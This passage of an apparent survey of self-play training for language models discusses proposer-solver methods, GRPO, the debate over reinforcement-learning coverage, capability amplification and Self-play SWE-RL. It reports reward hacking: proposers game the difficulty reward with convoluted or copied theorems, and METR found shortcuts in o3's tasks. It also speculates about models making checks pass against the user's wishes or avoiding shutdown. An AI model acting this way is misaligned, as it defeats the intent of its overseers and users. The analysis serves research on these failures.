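*R-Diverse* proposes a remedy for each form. The first keeps a permanent memory of past problems and penalises the proposer for reusing them in later rounds. The second measures variety by the reasoning skills that problems require instead of their wording. On ten tests of mathematics and general reasoning, the paper reports gains that last for more rounds than those of earlier self-play methods. The measure of skill is the weak point, since any method of deciding that two problems need the same reasoning can make mistakes that the proposer might learn to exploit.

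### Hard because it is unclear

A problem can also be difficult only because it is ambiguous. Suppose the proposer asks for the average speed of a car that does half its journey at 30 kilometres an hour and half at 60. If "half" refers to distance, the answer is 40. If it refers to time, the answer is 45. A solver that picks each reading half the time will match the proposer's answer half the time, which gives the proposer the maximum reward of 1. But the solver can already do both calculations, so training on this problem can only teach it to guess which reading the proposer meant.

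Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, observed a related failure in formal proof, where the Lean language rules out this kind of ambiguity. They aimed to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, served as both solver and proposer. For each unproved theorem, the proposer wrote a simpler related one, and the solver tried both.

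When the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty, its theorems became long and convoluted, even though Lean checked every proof attempt correctly. Eventually, more than 80% of the proposer's theorems ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and their conclusions grew to almost ten times the usual length. Proving such a statement requires proving only one of the alternatives, so the difficulty may lie mostly in finding the easy one.

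To prevent this, Bailey and colleagues used a third copy of the original model as a judge, which they call the Guide. The Guide scores each new theorem on how closely it relates to its target and how simply it is stated. They multiplied this score by the difficulty reward, so the proposer got little reward for an obscure theorem, however hard it was. The Guide depends on human judgment, because they wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they read the proposer's theorems and added rules against the faults they saw.

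| Version | Theorems used to prompt the proposer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Unproved targets | Best throughout; projected limit of 67.1% of targets proved |
| Without the Guide | Unproved targets | Behind at every stage; projected limit of 65.5% |
| Proposer never trained | Unproved targets | Better than no proposer, until the solver mastered its range of problems |
| Without the Guide or the targets | None | No better than no proposer |

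Bailey and colleagues projected the limits by fitting a curve to each run. The full method's limit was 7% higher than that of the best ordinary reinforcement learning baseline, which had no proposer. The Guide added only 1.6 points, and the fitted limit shifted by about 1.1% when they dropped some of the data, so the Guide's long-run benefit is uncertain. Showing the proposer the unproved theorems mattered much more. Without them, it produced many hard theorems, but practising on those did not help the model prove the target theorems.

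The gains on difficult theorems were modest. The full method eventually proved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. Bailey and colleagues also report that their model, with 7 billion weights, proved more theorems than a version with 671 billion weights. However, the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one had by then produced 6.3 million outputs, or about 1,900 for each target, though many of these were spent on practice theorems. The comparison shows what prolonged practice on a fixed set of problems can achieve, but it is little evidence of which model is better at mathematics.

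### Rewarding the direction of learning

Bailey and colleagues' proposer without targets shows that difficulty is a limited guide to choosing training problems. Two problems that the solver gets right half the time can have very different effects on the skills a developer cares about. SOAR, a method by Sundaram and colleagues, addresses this directly by training a copy of the solver on some new problems and measuring whether the copy improves on a reference set, but every reward then requires extra training runs.

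*CompassPlay* estimates the same thing without the extra runs. For each new problem, it computes the gradient, which lists how each of the solver's weights should change to handle that problem better. It computes another gradient from reference problems with known solutions, and rewards the proposer according to the cosine of the angle between the two. With only two weights, changes of (3, 4) and (4, 3) point in nearly the same direction and have a cosine of 0.96. Changes of (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0, so learning one has no immediate effect on the other. The cosine divides out the size of the gradients, because otherwise a problem can score well just by causing a large change. In a test, the cosine gave accuracy 2.3 points higher in coding and 3.0 points higher in mathematics than the score without this division.

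The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the three task types and training settings of Absolute Zero. The reference set, which the proposer never saw, contained 32 mathematics problems with solutions.

| Proposer's reward | Coding, 3 tests | Mathematics, 5 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| None (only the solver learns) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty, as in Absolute Zero | 56.9 | 47.7 |
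| Direction of learning | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The coding gain of 1.5 points is consistent across three runs of each method. The mathematics gain of 2.7 is less certain, because the three runs with the new reward varied by about as much as the gain. The reference problems also came from mathematics, so the training included some information about the subject. Computing the gradients raised the average processor time for a full run to 95 hours, from 71 with the difficulty reward. With equal processor time, the lead was only about a point in coding and less in mathematics.

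Zhao and colleagues found that the proposer's difficulty reward contributes little (second row). It added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics, though they ran the version without it only once.

In Lean, the reference was the solved theorem in the prompt, and the proposer learned to copy it. The fix was to multiply the reward by one minus the overlap between the new statement and the old one. If the two share 8 of their 12 distinct words and symbols, the overlap is two thirds and the reward falls to a third of its original value. Copies then made up less than 0.5% of proposals from round 60 onwards. Rewarding novelty alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so the direction of learning still helped.

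With this repair, the method needed 93 rounds to prove as many theorems as the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% fewer processor-hours. But by round 150 it had proved 2,031 theorems, only 21 more than the difficulty reward's 2,010. Progress is slow that late in training, so a lead of a few theorems can amount to dozens of rounds, and each method was run only once.

Other signs of drift appear even in a short run aimed at one target. Yoshiyama and colleagues found that the wording of the practice problems resembled the target most closely early in the run. This may be harmless, because a useful step towards a problem can look quite unlike it, but the solver improved little after the first ten rounds.

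### Taking problems from documents

All of these proposers have the same knowledge as the solver. Liu and colleagues argue that such a pair can't set challenges beyond the model's existing knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors. If the model has learned a false claim about chemistry, it will write questions that assume the claim and mark the false answer correct. Interpreters prevent this in code and proof checkers prevent it in formal mathematics, but most subjects have neither.

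SPICE (Liu et al., 2025), a self-play method, gives the proposer an advantage over the solver. The proposer reads a document from a large collection and writes a question based on it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the document. PasoDoble also gives its proposer material from a pretraining collection. SPADE's designer also starts from passages of real text, but it creates complete practice environments rather than single questions.

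Basing questions on documents helps with variety and with facts. A passage on soil chemistry leads to different questions from one on maritime law, whatever the proposer's habits, and the answer rests on the text rather than the model's memory. Documents help less with marking, because the proposer still has to extract the answer and can misread a passage or ask something it doesn't settle. The method also brings human writing back into training, so the claim that self-play needs no outside data no longer holds.

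### Collusion in backgammon and among proposers

Pollack and Blair saw a teacher and a student in self-play, and proposer–solver training makes those roles explicit. One of its failures closely resembles the mediocre stable state they described. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a common algorithm related to GRPO, it soon gave nearly the same answer each time it attempted a given theorem, so it solved each theorem either always or never. The proposer then received no reward and stopped learning, and the run ended no better than one without a proposer.

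The convoluted theorems are a different kind of failure from Pollack and Blair's stable state, in which training changes nothing. The proposer without a Guide kept changing, and it produced more usable problems as their quality fell. Two copies of a backgammon program are rewarded for opposite results, while a proposer is rewarded for how often the solver succeeds, not for what the solver learns. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer rewarded purely for the agent's failures can make tasks impossible, while one that shares the agent's reward can make them too easy. A reward that peaks at middling difficulty prevents both but still allows many useless problems in between.

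Outside tests expose either failure. Pollack and Blair needed Pubeval, and Bailey and colleagues could likewise judge their proposer only by counting the target theorems that the solver proved. Unproved theorems, reference solutions and documents do for a proposer some of what the dice do in backgammon, but people have to choose them, whereas the dice are part of the game's rules.

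## How each round improves the model, and where improvement stops

AlphaGo Zero's search played about 2,130 Elo points above the network that guided it, so every round of training gave the network better moves to learn. A language model needs some other source of answers better than its usual ones. The simplest method is to sample many answers and keep those a verifier accepts.

### From keeping right answers to GRPO

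In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced a training loop called STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. A model with 6 billion weights wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. The researchers kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there, since otherwise it would have trained only on questions it could already answer. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored about as well as a model 30 times its size that had been trained to answer directly.

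STaR is a form of expert iteration that replaces tree search with sampling and a verifier. The verifier was crude because it kept any reasoning that reached the right answer, and with five options per common-sense question, bad reasoning could do that a fifth of the time.

GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, learns from failures as well, because it scores each attempt against the others in its group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the score of attempt *i* as

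*A*(*i*) = (*r*(*i*) − *m*) / (σ + ε)

Here *r*(*i*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *m* is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight is right, it scores +2.65 and each failure scores −0.38. If four are right, each of them scores +1 and each failure scores −1. If all eight fail, every score is zero.

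Training then makes every token in an attempt more or less probable, in proportion to the attempt's score, *A*. GRPO limits the size of each update with a rule from PPO, an older algorithm. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. For each token, training tries to increase the smaller of ρ × *A* and clip(ρ) × *A*, where clip(ρ) keeps ρ between, say, 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer increases this value until the model has written new attempts.

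PPO also trains a second network to predict, at every token, how the attempt will turn out, much as AlphaZero's network estimates the value of a position. GRPO drops that network and instead uses the average reward of a group of attempts at the same problem. This saves memory, but every token in an attempt gets the same credit. If an attempt reaches the right answer after a pointless detour, the detour becomes more likely too, and only averaging over many attempts can correct this.

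### Scoring half-finished reasoning

Tree search could assign credit more precisely because it compares alternatives at each step. To do this, it has to evaluate unfinished work, and a partial solution is much harder to evaluate than a Go position. The board shows everything that matters for the rest of the game, but an early arithmetic error in a solution may or may not ruin the answer, and a clumsy start can still lead to a proof. Text also has no fixed set of legal moves, since a step could be a token, a sentence or a line of algebra.

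Developers can estimate the value of a partial solution by having the model finish it many times and counting the right answers. With 32 continuations per step, a 20-step solution takes 640 continuations. Each estimate is still rough, with a standard error of about nine percentage points when the true chance of success is 50%, so it can't distinguish a 50% chance from a 55% chance. The method also requires knowing the right answer, which is possible in training but not on a new problem.

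Search works well when a partial solution, like a board position, contains everything needed to continue. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. From 3, 5, 6 and 8, the step 5 − 3 = 2 leaves 2, 6 and 8, and the rest of the puzzle depends only on those three numbers (6 × 8 ÷ 2 = 24). GPT-4 solved 4% of the puzzles when it wrote out its reasoning in one pass and 74% when it searched over partial solutions and judged each one. AlphaProof's search had a similar advantage because Lean shows exactly what remains to be proved after every step. DeepSeek's researchers tried Monte Carlo tree search on reasoning in ordinary language while developing R1 and listed it among their unsuccessful attempts. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, and they found it hard to train a good value model.

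In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) ran search only in board games and trained a language model on the records. They first trained networks like MuZero's by self-play. From each selected position, they ran 50 simulations and converted the results into text giving the chosen move, at most one alternative, a likely reply and the effects on the board. A program replayed every line of play to confirm that it was legal. The training data also included questions about the board, such as how many legal moves there are.

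Training on these records, which contain no mathematics, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics tests from 24.1 to 36.6. Its win rate on games left out of training rose from 15% to 45%. Some of the mathematics gain may come from practice in giving orderly answers, as in SPIRAL's text games, and Molfetta and colleagues note that the size of the gains depends on the starting model. The search improves only the game-playing network. The language model learns from a finished set of records and never guides a new search, so, unlike in AlphaGo Zero, a stronger model doesn't lead to a stronger teacher.

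### The arithmetic of sampling

Sampling can only find answers that the model already gives from time to time. If one answer in 20 is right, 32 samples will all be wrong 19% of the time (0.95^32) and will include a right answer the other 81%.

| Chance that one answer is right | 8 samples | 32 samples | 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 34% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 23% |
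| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Base-model coverage limits training because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success and attempts come in groups of eight, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success. A language model gives every token some probability, so the chance of success is never exactly zero, but one in 10^50 is zero in practice.

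In Go, even two random players produce plenty of wins to learn from, because each faces an opponent as weak as itself. A hard mathematics problem doesn't get easier when the solver is weak, so a weak solver may never solve it and have no successes to learn from.

Training on problems the model sometimes solves can raise its chances on problems it has never solved, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

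### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how models did on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The measure was pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. The trained models did better at pass@1, but with tens or hundreds of samples the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics and science test, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about nine points at 128 samples. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

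Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate scores when a model gets many attempts at each problem, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. In a test on only two problems, text from the trained model was also highly probable under the base model, which suggests that training had mostly selected from habits the base model already had. By contrast, a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger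 model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of samples.

Yue and colleagues trained one model with six different algorithms, and each time its pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Reinforcement learning could therefore make a model far more reliable before reaching the limit, without adding any solution that the base model lacks.

Reliability matters a lot because a user without a verifier can't pick the right answer out of 256. Improving it can also extend what a model can do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of solving the whole problem, and 32 samples will probably not include a correct solution. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, that chance rises to 35%. The model can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach,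 without learning any new steps. Much of this gain would not show up in pass@256 on short problems.

Newer experiments give each side some support. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes 29 GSM8K problems that a small mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When the researchers sampled the untrained model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. In a separate run, they continued training for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even when they ignored mistakes in formatting. A shorter experiment would have missed this modest gain.

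Cai and colleagues tested ordinary reinforcement learning on five models with three sets of math problems. Average pass@256 fell by half a point, which seems to support Yue and colleagues, but the change varied widely between models.

| Starting model | Test | Before training | After ordinary reinforcement learning | After training with teacher examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
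| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 12.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 73.6 | 55.4 | 88.0 |

*Pass@256, in per cent.*

Ordinary reinforcement learning increased Qwen3-8B's coverage on all three tests and reduced the Llama model's on all three. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, and the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. Small differences on these tests therefore mean little, but the changes in the table are too large and too consistent within each model to dismiss.

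The last column shows Cai and colleagues' remedy. They sampled each problem up to 256 times to find those that the model barely solved or just failed to solve. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these, trained the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had not solved in 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the base models had solved. This took at most 60 outside examples per model, but they came from a stronger model, which self-play is supposed to do without.

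The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved and describes an emerging middle position. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems near the edge of its ability. The ten-step example suggests why, since a model could solve such problems by combining familiar steps in better ways.

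### Self-play without outside data

Self-play might do better than training on fixed problems, because the proposer can write easier problems that lead up to the hard ones. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested this on Absolute Zero's coding models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The trained models again did better at small *k* and the base models at large *k*, but this time the drop at large *k* was not statistically significant. Self-play may therefore preserve coverage better than ordinary reinforcement learning does, and Chae and colleagues suggest this is because the proposer's problems are varied.

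They also argue mathematically that this kind of training can't give probability to solutions outside the base model's range. Strictly, the argument covers only solutions that the base model could never produce, and a network gives almost every solution some probability. In practice, the limit is that the model has too few successes to learn from. Yoshiyama and colleagues ran into this limit when their practice problems didn't help on targets that the starting model almost never solved.

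Chae and colleagues found that the solver's output became less varied during training, and that this happened faster when the proposer trained too. When they rewarded the proposer most for problems that the solver gets right half the time, final accuracy fell by 2%, even though GRPO's scores have the largest effect at that difficulty.

Gains from language-model self-play usually shrink after a few rounds. Liu and colleagues note that R-Zero levels off by then, and the hallucination detector made most of its gain in the first of three rounds. AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and 3.1 million steps, enough for about 3,100 candidate networks. Its progress slowed over time, but DeepMind saw none of the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led people to expect.

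Rounds and scores aren't directly comparable across these systems. One round of R-Zero includes many weight updates, and test accuracy can't exceed 100%, while an Elo rating has no ceiling. Still, the contrast fits how the methods work. AlphaGo Zero's games stayed evenly matched, and its search kept finding moves that the network had missed. A solver's problems drift towards those it always solves and those it never solves, and the proposer has only the solver's own knowledge to draw on when writing new problems of intermediate difficulty.

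### SPIN: stopping at the human data

In 2024, Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which has a stopping point by design and needs no verifier. It starts from prompts with reference answers written or chosen by people. In each round, the current model writes its own answer to every prompt, and training makes the reference answers more probable relative to the model's own. The new model then writes the answers for the next round.

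Suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. The reference data has A 80% of the time, while the model picks each one 50% of the time. Training pairs a random reference reply with a random reply from the model. The reference is A and the model's reply is B in 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of pairs. The reverse happens in 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. In the remaining pairs, the replies match and cancel out. With the usual logistic loss, full training multiplies the model's odds of choosing A over B by 40/10, from 1:1 to 4:1, so it now picks A 80% of the time. In the next round, each kind of mismatch makes up 16% of pairs, so training changes nothing.

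In practice, a model takes several rounds to get close to the reference data. Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model raised its average score on a standard group of tests from 58.14 to 63.16. SPIN got more out of the data than a single pass of imitation had, but the model stops learning from its opponent once its answers match the reference answers. If people give the wrong answer to a question 20% of the time, so will a perfectly trained SPIN model. AlphaGo Zero did not have this limit because its training target came from search and the results of games.

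### Many calls to a model in place of search

In a 2017 post, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a closer counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's search. He suggested making a model more capable by calling it many times on one question. The model might break the question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate call, and combine the results. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer in a single call, and the next round uses the improved model.

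| | AlphaGo Zero | Capability amplification |
|---|---|---|
| What training improves | A network that chooses moves | A model that answers questions |
| How it gets a better answer | 1,600 simulations guided by the network | Many calls to the model |
| What the next version learns | The search's move probabilities | The answer that the calls produced together |
| Outside check | The result of the game | None built in |

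Whether one round helps depends on the question. If ten calls can each do one part of a task that a single call can't manage, the combined answer may be far from anything a single call would produce, however many times it was sampled. This offers a way past the coverage limit, as the Game of 24 illustrates. But if each of ten sub-answers is right 95% of the time and the final answer needs them all, it is right only about 60% of the time, and a single direct attempt might do better.

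AlphaGo Zero could improve despite mistakes in its search because the result of each game corrected them. Amplification has no such correction when nobody can check the answer. Christiano proposed it as a method for alignment, which means training AI systems to do what people want. In his version, the model's initial judgment comes from people, so each round has to preserve what they wanted as well as add ability. AlphaGo Zero shows that alternating amplification and imitation can work for a long time in a game with an exact simulator, but it is weaker evidence for questions without one.

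### The dispute over human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, thinks human data is the main limit. In April 2025, he and Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning, published the paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that agents will reach superhuman ability mainly by learning from their own experience, which will eventually far exceed the human data behind today's systems. The agents would use world models, which predict the consequences of actions much as MuZero's learned model did, and would keep learning for months or years.

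Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reports that he compares human data to a fossil fuel that gave the field a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, and that by September it had hired six people it calls cofounders. One is Wojciech Czarnecki, who led the study that likened games to spinning tops.

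The sums are better evidence of investors' confidence than of the answer to the technical question. Czarnecki and two of the other hires also worked with Silver on AlphaStar, whose designers found that human games were critical. AlphaProof, which Silver contributed to, also began with human-written code and mathematics. AlphaGo Zero's wins over programs that had started from human games remain the best evidence for his view, but few fields have an exact simulator and an evenly matched opponent, as Go does.

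Many researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still expect language models to go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. The coverage experiments can support either their view or Silver's. If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what pretraining supplied, then human data does cap today's methods, as Silver says. But without pretraining there would be almost nothing to sharpen, because a random network would practically never solve a mathematics problem. The disagreement is about whether some kind of experience can supply the early successes that human text now provides.

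Sutton has since become more sceptical of synthetic data. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises an interview in which he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, call it "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning from the world itself. Their objection also applies to self-play on model-written problems.

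### Pretraining from nothing

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model can learn with no human data in its training set. They started with two small networks with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a language with eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, which can in principle express any computation. Each program runs and prints bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The learner trains to predict each next byte, as a language model predicts the next token.

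They first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner predicted badly, but a program can earn that reward by printing random bytes. They instead compared the change a program's output would make to the learner's weights with the change in those weights since the halfway point of training so far. The reward is high when the two changes align, which favours programs that extend something the learner has begun to learn. CompassPlay uses a similar reward for the direction of learning, but it needs external reference problems.

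By round 512, the generator had written programs that print the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, wrapping around after 255). Drawing programs at random from the same language would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce one. The learner also gained some ability to infer a task from examples. When shown pairs of numbers with their sums, it needed about four examples to get the lower half of each byte right and about eight to get the upper half right.

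Cowsik and colleagues then measured the learner's prediction error on real text, images, speech, music and DNA, none of which it had trained on. The error fell with the amount of computation *C* along a curve of the form *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α). For text, α was 0.123, so doubling the computation reduced the gap between the error and its floor *E* by about 8%. Published values for models trained on real text correspond to reductions of 3% to 7%. A learner trained on random programs improved much more slowly. Training on data from a hand-designed artificial grammar did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

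Comparing rates can mislead because α measures how fast the error approaches its floor, not how low the floor is. Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor without real data, because computation alone cannot reveal facts such as the capital of France. They call such facts contingent information, as distinct from patterns that recur everywhere, such as repetition and nesting. Their networks had fewer than 25 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Qwen3-4B. They also chose some training settings by checking the error on real text and DNA, which leaked information about the real data into training. The settings carry little information, so this leak probably matters less than the small scale.

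The self-play learner also served as the starting point for ordinary pretraining. On images it needed 421 million tokens to converge, compared with 588 million for a network that started from random weights, and on recorded sounds it needed 320 million instead of 496 million. These figures exclude the computation spent on self-play. By the end of training, the gap in error between the two had narrowed considerably. At this size, self-play replaced some of the natural data the network needed but did little to improve its final performance.

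## From winning games to pursuing goals in open-ended work

Cowsik and colleagues started their networks from random weights, but an agent built from a pretrained language model starts with some useful skills. Given a program with a failing test, it can already search the files, change code, rerun the test and try something else, although it may do all of this badly. Self-play turned random players into superhuman ones without a stronger teacher, and perhaps it could also make a weakly goal-directed model strongly goal-directed.

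Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to programming in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. They note that AlphaZero reached superhuman play with only the rules as input, and hope that agents practising on real software will eventually surpass people at understanding, changing and creating it. Their argument depends on four premises.

- Continued practice keeps producing progress, as it did in Go.
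- The weak model succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.
- Skill gained in practice carries over to different tasks.
- Practice makes the model more goal-directed in general, and not only better at particular tasks.

### The sense in which AlphaZero is an agent

AlphaZero is an agent in the sense that it chooses actions for their expected consequences. It compares moves by their expected result, looks ahead to the opponent's replies, and changes its plan when the opponent makes an unexpected move. It can give up a piece now for an advantage that appears many moves later.

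AlphaZero's skill is much broader than its goal, which its designers set by scoring a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Self-play did not change that goal. If the scores were reversed, the same training would make it skilled at losing, as Samuel noted of his checkers program.

The goal also ends with the game. Suppose AlphaZero leads a two-game match 1–0, so a draw in the second game would win the match. A human player would probably choose safe moves. AlphaZero would play as it always does, because its input includes the board but not the match score. It also can't plan to get more computer chips or to avoid being switched off, because it searches only over positions and moves.

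AlphaZero therefore shows that self-play can greatly increase skill at a fixed goal. A lasting goal, by contrast, is one that a system keeps across many situations, including those in which nobody has asked for it. A language model usually gets its goal from its instructions, and practice on thousands of tasks may simply make it better at pursuing whatever goal it receives. Practice could also leave it with an aim that it carries from task to task, such as making the checks pass regardless of what the user wanted. The shortcuts that METR found in o3's research tasks fit this possibility, but a simpler explanation is that the model had learned some tricks that work in sandboxes.

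To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test whether a model pursues the same aim in unfamiliar settings where that aim conflicts with its instructions. The self-play experiments on software, web search and tool use measured success rates, which are evidence of skill, so the fourth premise remains largely untested.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

A system without lasting goals could still cause rapid change if a simple method took it past human skill in many fields at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether this could happen. In the scenario, which they called "foom", a single AI system quickly outgrows the rest of the world.

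Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge and specialised components from many companies should prevent rapid gains. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, was simpler than its predecessors, and came from one laboratory. Computer Go had gone from never threatening a professional to far beyond human play in about two years, without any program improving its own design.

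Hanson replied that the dispute was about how one system's abilities compared with the rest of the world's across tasks as broad as the economy. He said computer science already had simple tools that were superhuman at narrow jobs, such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most practical problems still required complex combinations of such tools, and most of the work was managing that complexity. He conceded that neither view could easily be proven wrong. In an earlier post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he had argued that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements and that big jumps are rare.

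Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this reply. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system, and that a defender of Hanson's view could say the wider world contains many facts that are hard to learn even for a very fast thinker. He asked people to write this assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

Later evidence supports Yudkowsky on some points and Hanson on others. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi within about a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's post, observed that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple standard design and a lot of computation to beat more specialised programs. Hanson had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress, and language models have made that look far too slow. Yudkowsky later wrote that general ability had needed even less complexity than he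 expected. He added that this made it more plausible for AI to stay for a while above human ability but short of superintelligence, because fast gains no longer required a system that improves itself.

On the other hand, language models got their breadth from the accumulated knowledge in human writing, which AlphaGo Zero did without. Developers also buy training environments from specialised start-ups, which resembles the market of suppliers that Hanson expected. DeepMind did not keep its lead in Go either, since the open-source program KataGo is also superhuman.

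The main disagreement is about what a learner can work out for itself. Good play in Go follows entirely from the rules, so a learner can rediscover it with enough practice. Wei and colleagues imagine a person who can interact only with a Python interpreter, as in Absolute Zero. That person could master every detail of the language but would never learn what real software projects contain. On this narrower question, Hanson's caution has held up better.

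According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the evidence that would change Hanson's mind includes large single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. He also regards the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of progress, and by that measure a victory in one more game would count for little.

### Planting and repairing bugs

Wei and colleagues respond to their own thought experiment by letting the model practise inside real software projects. Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, starts with a sandbox that holds a project's code and everything needed to run it. One model plays two roles, injector and solver. As the injector, it works out how to run the project's tests, damages the code, and then removes or weakens some tests to hide the damage. As the solver, it sees the damaged code and the removed or weakened tests in their original form, and has to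 make all the tests pass.

Before using a bug, the system runs the tests to check that some that passed on the original code now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the failure. It also deletes the project's history, where the solver could find the original code, and restores the original tests before grading a repair. Failed repairs become new bugs, since they resemble the mistakes programmers make by accident.

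Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a 32-billion-weight version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet had reinforcement learning. The share of issues it resolved rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 harder ones. As a baseline, they trained the same model in the same sandboxes on issues and tests that people had written or selected. The self-play model scored higher than the baseline on both benchmarks throughout training, although the measurement error on SWE-bench Verified was about two points.

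The gains carried over to benchmarks that describe problems in ordinary English, even though the practice bugs came only with tests. Both the practice bugs and the benchmarks still involve repairing code in existing projects.

People contributed more than the term self-play suggests, since they had written the projects and the tests. The injector's instructions also mattered. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. It learned more when they told it to delete large pieces of code, and most when it could also undo changes from the project's history. Rewarding the injector for making harder bugs barely helped, much as in Absolute Zero.

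### Whether the weak model needs a teacher

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang et al., 2026) tested the premise that a weak model can learn enough from its own successes. It reimplemented Self-play SWE-RL with Qwen3-Coder-30B and examined the model's attempts to repair 63 planted bugs, four per bug. The model failed all four attempts on 47 bugs and succeeded every time on 3. GRPO learns nothing from a bug when every attempt has the same result, so only 13 bugs were useful for training.

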